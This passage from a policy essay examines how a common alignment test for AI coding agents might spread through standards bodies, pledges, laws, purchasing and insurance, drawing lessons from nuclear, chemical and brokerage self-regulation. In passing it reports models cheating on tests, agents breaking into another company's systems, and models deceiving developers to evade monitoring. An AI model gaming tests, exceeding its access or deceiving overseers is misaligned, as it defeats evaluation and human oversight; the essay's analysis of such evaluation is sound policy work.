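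Rules written for hosted models might not suit open-weight developers. Hassabis wanted developers to help fix critical vulnerabilities after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or add a monitor, but a company that has published the weights can't recall every copy. Users of an open model also choose the harness and prompt, so a standard based on one company's product would leave out many of the ways people run it. These are good reasons to include open-weight developers in the drafting, but not to exempt their models from testing, because a dangerous model is harder to control once people have downloaded it.

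Hassabis proposed giving open-source representatives seats on the board and exempting models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. The framework would treat open and closed frontier models alike, and any organization could join the frontier group by building a capable enough model. The exemption deals with the cost for small developers, but the seats would solve the drafting problem only if SAFA keeps them and fills them before it adopts its first rules.

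Without Chinese developers, any comparison would have a large gap. Kahn describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the best American models in July. Hassabis would have covered foreign models by making the test a condition of access to the American market, which might also have made it an informal world standard. A voluntary body could not impose that condition. It could test a Chinese open-weight model after release without permission, but it could not see the model beforehand or read the company's internal records.

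China also hopes to shape global rules through its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China has no institute in the international network of evaluators, though it takes part in SC 42. The 2024 paper's suggestion of starting with incident plans seems sensible for American and Chinese companies. They could agree on how to report a runaway agent without showing each other their models or settling how to score a refusal.

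SAFA could also duplicate the work of government testers. Some members of its working group reportedly thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to add more evaluations. This is a reasonable case for a second tester, but SAFA and CAISI had not agreed on how to divide the work. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) describes a similar problem with an order the White House shelved in May. Under the order, companies might have shared models with the US government for up to 90 days before release, and it was unclear whether they could let allied countries test them during that time.

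Adding testers would not necessarily increase trust, since an administration that rejected a director for having worked at Anthropic may not accept results from a body that Anthropic helps to run. An unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained more broadly, according to 李, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by creating a new institution. All three of SAFA's founders already belong to the Forum, so they should be able to explain what SAFA would do that the Forum can't. SAFA could reportedly take a direct part in testing, but that was one of the points still under discussion in September.

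### How a choice of forum slows adoption

If several bodies publish evaluations for cheating, a developer can choose the one that suits its model. Suppose one body prescribes a loose prompt and another the strictest prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loose prompt and 1% with the strictest. Its developer could adopt the strict version, report 1%, and truthfully say it had followed a recognized standard.

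The bodies would have reason to allow this. A voluntary body needs members for its funding and influence, and companies can leave if its rules embarrass them. A strict body could still attract companies that want to stand out, and Hassabis expected developers to value the prestige of the frontier label. But a model would earn that label by being capable, so a company would need a separate reason to seek a strict test of whether its model behaves well.

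Splitting developers between bodies also makes results less comparable, and comparability is the main benefit of a standard. In the earlier model of adoption, a developer gained 6s − 4 from using a shared test, where s was the share of its rivals using the same one. Suppose five developers all adopt a test, but three choose one version and two choose another.

| Arrangement | Share of rivals on the same test | Gain per developer |
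|---|---|---|
| All five use one test | 100% | 2 |
| Three developers use test A | 50% | −1 |
| Two developers use test B | 25% | −2.5 |

The table probably overstates the loss, because a rival that uses a different test also has to pay for testing and may delay a product. If developers lose no business to rivals on the other test, the three developers on one test break even and the two on the other lose 1 each. In both cases, every developer has adopted a standard and none is better off.

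Taking part in many bodies is expensive too. OpenAI lists nine standards efforts that it belongs to or works with, including SC 42, a consortium led by NIST, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia. Some of them deal with unrelated matters, such as secure logins and the origin of images, so fewer than nine overlap. Still, a company with a large policy staff can follow all the relevant drafts and push for its preferred wording in each, while a small developer or a university group might manage only one.

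Rival standards also give companies an excuse to wait. A developer that built its release process around the international network's guidance in July might have had to change it for SAFA in January. Any company that moved to SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's advice faced a similar problem when OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. It makes sense for each company to wait until it knows which standard will last, but if they all wait, none will.

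### Why several bodies may still be useful

Early agreement on a bad test could be worse than a delay. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what to standardize for advanced AI, when to do it and who should be responsible. OpenAI's automatic grader marked tactful refusals as failures until staff read the answers. If a single world body had written that grader into a standard revised only every five years, companies might have spent years training their models to avoid tactful refusals.

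Several bodies can try different prompts and graders at the same time, and they are less likely to all make the same mistakes. They can also divide the work. SC 42 is well placed to settle terminology, which needs broad agreement and changes slowly. The international network can update advice on running tests more quickly, and Appia could help auditors apply it. The 2024 paper recommends this kind of division, with government safety institutes taking part in every group to keep the standards consistent.

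These bodies also cooperate. The international network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, so a developer that follows the network's guidance has probably done some of the work needed to follow NIST's. The network plans to cover agents' abilities next. SC 42 has formal arrangements for working with the European bodies.

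The rival bodies have less reason to differ on reporting rules than on tests. In 2024, NIST considered shared practices for testing and evaluation urgent and ready for standardization, while it wanted more basic research on interpreting models. The bodies could all require reports to include the exact prompt, the harness, the number of runs and the definition of cheating without agreeing on which test is best. They could also run their competing tests on the same few models, including at least one open-weight model that anyone can check. If two tests ranked those models very differently, the bodies would know that the tests measured different things before asking any company to delay a release over the result.

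## Voluntary pledges, laws and purchasing requirements

A voluntary standards body can publish a method for testing coding agents, but it can't make developers use it. Governments can require a test by law, and customers and insurers can refuse to buy or insure a model without a test result. So far, no pledge, and no American or European law in force, requires developers to run a common alignment test.

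| Instrument | Does it require an alignment test? | Does it name a method? | Are results comparable and public? | What if a company doesn't comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No | Frameworks are public but differ | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies must monitor alignment, but no test is specified | No | No duty to publish | No penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None reported | Companies share alerts about serious incidents | None reported |
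| US hacking tests, August 2026 | No, only hacking ability | Yes, but it is secret | Not public | Taking part is voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Partly, through loss of control | No, only quality requirements | Full reports go to the EU, with some public summaries | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Summaries are public but not comparable | Up to $1 million per violation |
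| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (House proposal) | Outside evaluators inside each company | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Yes, including loss of control | The government would set it | Tests could be classified | At least $1 million a day |

### From the first pledges to the White House accord

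In 2023, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. Some called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul in 2024 were due by a summit in Paris the following February. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted only twelve.

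President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which each company must have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' "capabilities and alignment" and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways
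- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The clause on hacking covers what a model does as well as what it can do, so a propensity test would be a natural way to check it. But the auditor only has to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so it could approve a company that intended to run a weak cheating test and ran it correctly.

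On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

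Companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must finish the standards that the auditors will check. Each company also writes its own standards, so six auditors could work from six different documents. The audits themselves have no deadline. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the government and companies have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must cover.

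Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, which can sue companies for misleading the public. The FTC's chair is a vice chair of the task force, but the agency would have little to enforce because companies can easily keep a promise to hire an auditor.

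The accord could still lead to a common test. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that the government might eventually turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this move toward self-regulation positive in many ways, though it leaves other questions open.

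Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have signed both the call and the White House accord, so neither document covers all frontier developers.

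### The secret hacking tests

In August, the White House finalized a common, voluntary method for testing how well AI models can hack, under an executive order from June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the threshold for concern is classified (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Only selected companies will know the details, according to Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

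There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and a detailed description of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But customers can't use a secret result to compare products, and researchers can't check whether the test is any good.

The government finished this framework weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the tests measure only capability, so two models with equal hacking skill could get the same result even if only one tends to leave its test environment.

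### Following one's own framework or a common test

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

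The developer decides how to make those assessments. Suppose one company commits in its framework to running a cheating test with a strict prompt, and another commits to running the same test with a loose one. The two companies could sell equally untrustworthy agents and report cheating rates as far apart as GPT-5's 1% and 92%, while both followed their frameworks. California could act if either company broke its commitment or misled the public, but not simply because a company had chosen an easier test.

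If both companies had to use a common test, they would have the same prompt, harness and grader. The regulator could then check them against one rule, and customers could compare the results. But someone would have to choose the test, and California has so far avoided doing so.

Existing frameworks differ even in the kind of evidence they use. METR found that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Only seven of the twelve frameworks address how to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

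SB 53 could still help a common test spread. Each framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body published a good test for cheating, large developers would have to address it publicly or leave an obvious gap in their frameworks, without any change to the law. However, a developer could use its explanation to justify not following the standard.

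Its rules on incidents are less helpful for alignment testing. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state. But this applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it, so a bad score on a deception test would not by itself qualify.

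The penalties are small for the largest companies. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every 53 minutes. If skipping a test let that developer launch a product a week earlier, and the product brought in a tenth of its revenue, the extra week would be worth about $19 million. The fine alone would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, though further violations, lawsuits and bad publicity would raise the cost.

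New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has also followed California's approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Similar laws make it easier for a developer to use one framework everywhere, but different developers' frameworks can still differ from one another.

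### Europe's requirements for a good test

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a common method. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such protocol is widely accepted for evaluating a model's propensities. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted.

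Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, including through misalignment or deception. Appendix 3 sets requirements for the evaluations:

- The results must be valid, reproducible and relevant to conditions outside the test.
- Testers must use up-to-date techniques to bring out the model's abilities and tendencies, and to reduce the chance that it deceives them.
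- The test setup must match the tools and software that the model is expected to have in use.
- Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

These rules would improve many of the tests described earlier. A company that sells a coding agent with a full set of tools could not rely only on a test in a bare harness. But reproducible results aren't necessarily comparable. Appendix 3 does not prescribe a prompt, so evaluators could reproduce either of GPT-5's rates by reusing the prompt that produced it.

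The code also allows evaluators to assess a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (the tools and access it has) "and/or" effects. A signatory might therefore argue that its model lacks the skills to escape control, without measuring whether it would try. That argument is reasonable for a weak model, but less reassuring when agents have already broken into another company's systems.

Signatories send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

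A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. If it expected to be fined that much when caught, a 7% chance of getting caught would make the expected fine larger than the $19 million it could gain by launching a week early.

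### Proposals in Congress

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the proposal but mentions no common test. Evaluators inside a company could see discarded runs and check which model the company tested, but they would still need a way to compare that model with other companies' models.

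The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying an advanced system. The program would offer a common set of standardized tests for dangers such as loss of control, although classified results would be of little use to customers.

Both remain proposals. Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind, and at the end of September Duball described Congress as being at an impasse. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

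### Government purchasing

A government can also set conditions as a customer. In July 2025, Trump issued *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which orders agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. These requirements concern how a model tends to behave, and suppliers that break the resulting contract terms may have to pay to remove their models. But Trump also told officials to avoid being too prescriptive and to let suppliers comply in different ways, such as by disclosing their own evaluations. Federal buyers can therefore demand certain behavior without a common way to measure it.

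The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government customer can apply. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. PYMNTS reports that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges accepted the argument that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk.

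In this case, the government used its purchasing power to penalize an AI company that wanted more restrictions on its models. The dispute was not about a test result. A future administration could use the same power to demand alignment tests, but developers would have little reason to build a lasting testing program around a requirement that might disappear after an election.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts AI with weapons, which must pass safety reviews and independent tests before American forces can use them. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to adopt commercial AI without equivalent rules. The paper proposes that federal agencies create a common scale of AI hazards, including loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would draw on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Developers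 could not place their models on it consistently without agreed tests, so the agencies would have to settle much of the disagreement over test methods.

### Large customers and insurers

A bank that buys coding agents could write a shared test into its contracts. The contract could require each supplier to run a named cheating test 475 times on the exact version it delivers, and to report the prompt, the cheating rate and the margin of error. The bank could also refuse updates until the supplier repeats the test. One customer can usually set such terms without raising the antitrust problems that developers face when they agree among themselves.

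Making a shared alignment test a condition of sale remains a proposal. It does not appear to be standard practice, though most contracts are private. Customers would also have to agree on which test to request, or each supplier could end up running dozens of slightly different ones.

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to use the same test. Suppose an agent has a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 million loss. An insurer would need to charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected loss. If good test results justified lowering the estimated chance to 0.2%, that minimum premium would fall to $200,000. A developer could spend several hundred thousand dollars on testing and still save money.

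Insurers cannot easily estimate the chance of loss from a cheating rate. They set car premiums using records of millions of drivers and accidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents. An insurer can respond to this uncertainty by charging more or by declining to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has created optional exclusions for generative AI.

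The startup AIUC, which launched publicly in 2025, combines its own standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. These are aimed at companies that sell or use agents, so they would affect frontier developers mainly through their customers.

Governments could create more demand for insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends requiring cover for certain uses of AI and imposing strict liability for some harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A developer liable for more of the damage would have more reason to buy insurance, and its insurer would have more reason to demand a reliable test. But insurance would work poorly for the worst disasters, because the losses could exceed what any insurer can pay.

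### Should a common test be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory testing is that it removes the disadvantage of going first. In the earlier model of adoption, a developer that adopted a test alone lost business to rivals that didn't. A law can make all developers start on the same day, and a large enough penalty can stop any of them from dropping the test.

Some developers support legal requirements for evaluation. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) recommends mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. These companies might benefit if the rules burden smaller competitors more, but Microsoft's proposal covers only models at the "true frontier", which would reduce that advantage.

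Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's risks requires strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The Trump administration disagrees. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and Trump has said that the companies should police themselves.

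Other objections are practical. *Policy on AI Exponential*, an essay Anthropic released with its proposal for a testing law, concedes that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They favor SB 53's approach because it produces evidence for later rules, though they don't consider it sufficient. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

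SWE-bench Verified supports the warning against acting too early. If a government had made this coding test compulsory in 2025, the law might still have required developers to report their scores after OpenAI abandoned the test. A test for cheating could also become outdated if newer models learned to recognize it.

Compulsory tests can also reward companies for completing the procedure instead of making their models safer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, a duty to fix problems, and clear responsibility for doing so. The White House accord requires companies to fix the problems they identify, but it sets no measurement standard and no penalty for failing to do so.

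These objections apply much more strongly to a permanent test with a fixed pass mark than to compulsory disclosure. Lawmakers could already require every developer to publish its prompts, harness, number of runs and definition of cheating. They could then require developers to run the current version of a recognized test, while allowing a specialist body to replace the test's tasks each year. That body would have considerable power over companies' legal duties, so it would need a public procedure for changing the test and a way for developers to appeal. Microsoft proposes that governments build on the industry's standards but keep authority over the requirements.

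## Industries that regulated themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking

American stockbrokers have long worked under an arrangement much like the one Microsoft proposes. Nuclear plant operators have a less formal version. Chemical companies began regulating themselves without outside inspectors or real penalties, and researchers have measured what happened to their pollution and accidents.

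### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards alongside strict government rules. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which drew on more than a hundred interviews, found that each company had operated in isolation before the Three Mile Island accident. The title comes from the first chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), who said that every licensed operator was a hostage of every other, because an accident at one plant would affect them all. The blogger Devanney points out that reactor owners are also tied together financially, because the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, requires all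 of them to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that plant's own insurance.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, another presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspected each site every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks analyzing data from the plant. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that inspection only.
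2. The team spends two weeks at the plant, where it examines maintenance, training and safety culture and watches operators handle simulated emergencies.
3. It takes another week or two to write the report and review it with INPO's president.
4. The plant responds with a plan to fix the problems. INPO follows weak plants closely and arranges help from other companies.

Each site gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5, which the public never sees. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives privately and reveals every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. About 10–15% of the 66 sites, or roughly seven to ten, had a 3 or 4.

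Embarrassment might not move every executive, and INPO has no legal authority over utilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office. But the industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's grades in setting premiums and charges well-run plants less. It expects its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried to leave. INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant.

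The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this system. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's responses did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Even with the regulator's support, INPO took until 1988, more than three years, to change the plant's management.

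INPO's authority had also grown by then. Some members challenged it in INPO's first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it, according to slides from CSIS (2011), a Washington research institute.

### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

The Oil Spill Commission thought INPO appeared to have helped. Over three decades, plants became more efficient, emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the industry's collective radiation figures fell to about a sixth of their 1980s level. However, according to a document on the NRC's website, every American operator has belonged to INPO since it began, so there are no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

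The combined system has also missed serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC later estimated that no American incident since Three Mile Island had come closer to a meltdown, yet it had rated Davis-Besse among the top plants for the preceding year (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011). INPO did not issue that rating, but its regular inspections had not prevented the damage either.

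Critics object most to the secrecy of INPO's reports. The advocacy group Public Citizen compared 56 of them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Confidential reports may make staff more willing to admit mistakes, but they keep outsiders from knowing whether the problems were fixed. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

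INPO puts far more labor into its inspections than AI evaluators have so far. Twenty people working two five-day weeks at a plant put in 200 person-days, while METR's three-person investigation at OpenAI took 18. Cost is a smaller obstacle. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to just under $1 million per reactor, about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. INPO's two-year inspection schedule would be too slow for AI, since Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in less than a year.

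### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry. Canadian companies launched a safety program called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989.

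*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others. It tracked those prices for five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost another company in the same line of business about 0.3% of its market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the program began, the loss was negligible.

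This apparent success rests on investors' reactions, which are poor evidence of what companies did inside their plants. Responsible Care required every member of the association to adopt ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. The codes set no target for emissions. A company had to keep reducing waste but chose by how much, and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for failing to comply but had not done so by 2000.

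*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced pollution faster than non-members. It used data on emissions that factories had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which about 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, separately for each line of business and year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions:

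score = E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

Here E is the plant's weighted emissions, s is its size, measured by number of employees, and the other terms describe the usual relationship between size and emissions in that line of business. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than expected for its size and products. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each company's plants and compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

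Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster afterward. In the simpler models, members improved significantly more slowly. The difference was not significant in models that controlled for each company's or plant's fixed characteristics, but those models estimated the program's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership brought no visible benefit than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

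The comparison with non-members casts doubt on whether the program worked. Without it, an association could have cited only its members' progress and presented the program as a success, because the industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

Together, the two studies suggest that Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. Barnett and King found that the program mainly reduced the damage that accidents at member companies did to other companies, and suggest that greater openness may have reassured investors. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King worries that such programs "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators".

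### Accidents and outside certification

The evidence on accidents is more favorable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants had serious accidents more often than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. But more dangerous plants may have been more likely to belong to the program, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated how many accidents members would have had outside it. Using their main method, they estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%.

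This effect is large but uncertain. It was significant only at the 10% level, according to slides for the researchers' talk *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and a method that matched similar plants put the reduction at just 0.66 per 100. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group PIRG, counted about 1,800 accidents a year at member companies from 1990 to 2003 and found no decline. That count had no comparison group and relied on reports of oil and chemical discharges, while the academic study counted accidents with at least one death or three hospitalizations.

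In the slides, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a plausible reason why a company might prevent accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can achieve much of the reduction through closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and may bring no profit. An AI developer has a similar reason to stop its agents from deleting customers' files before it spends money on preventing rare deception that customers don't notice.

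The association tightened the program in response to criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of plant security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members also needed outside certification.

Certification doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Li and colleagues tested the effect of adding certification, while Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's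 earlier accident study tested membership before certification began, so the two results don't conflict.

A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked management systems. An inspector can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing emissions even if the procedure achieves little. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, has the same limitation.

The trade association also lobbied for the companies whose conduct it was supposed to improve. The Oil Spill Commission advised the oil industry to keep any safety body separate from its lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. AI developers could avoid this conflict of interest by barring their standards body from lobbying.

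### Stockbrokers and compulsory membership

With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the American public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit funded by the industry. FINRA writes rules on how brokers treat customers, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It can also bar individual brokers, so a dishonest one can't escape punishment by changing employers. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers, too many for it to rely on embarrassing them in private meetings.

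Membership became compulsory in stages. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Members of FINRA's predecessor could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which put great commercial pressure on firms to join. For a time, firms could choose direct SEC supervision instead, but Congress removed this option in 1983. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when its predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

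The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. This supervision can protect collective rules from antitrust claims. In 1975, the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust case over restrictions on trading mutual fund shares, partly because the SEC had authority over those restrictions. AI developers that enforced a shared test without a supervising agency would lack this protection.

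FINRA's job is also easier because brokers' work leaves financial records. Under a long-standing guideline, a markup of more than 5% is usually hard to justify. If a broker buys a bond for $1,000 and immediately sells it to a customer for $1,100, an inspector can calculate the 10% markup without debating the broker's intentions. Other offenses, such as recommending an unsuitable investment, take more judgment to identify.

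A looser program for investment banks failed. In 2004, the SEC let the largest banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary scheme. The Oil Spill Commission recounts that banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated the danger from mortgage investments, and that in 2008 the SEC's chairman closed the program and called it "fundamentally flawed". This program also had a regulator behind it, so a regulator's presence is not enough if companies can choose whether to submit to it.

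Some critics think FINRA is too lenient. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct and that past offenders were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry within a year, and FINRA could have barred more of them. But the economists could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, while INPO publishes no equivalent for nuclear plants.

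FINRA also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Madoff's firm was a member, and Madoff had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The fraud was in the firm's investment-advice business, which was outside FINRA's authority, but a review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. The SEC, which did have authority over that business, missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. An AI standards body limited to released models would similarly lack authority over internal ones, such as the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

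Brokers complain that FINRA, the private body that regulates them, has too much power over their livelihoods. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it probably unconstitutional for a private organization to put a company out of business without prior government review. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to keep models off the market, it would probably need to require government review before a ban took effect.

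### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

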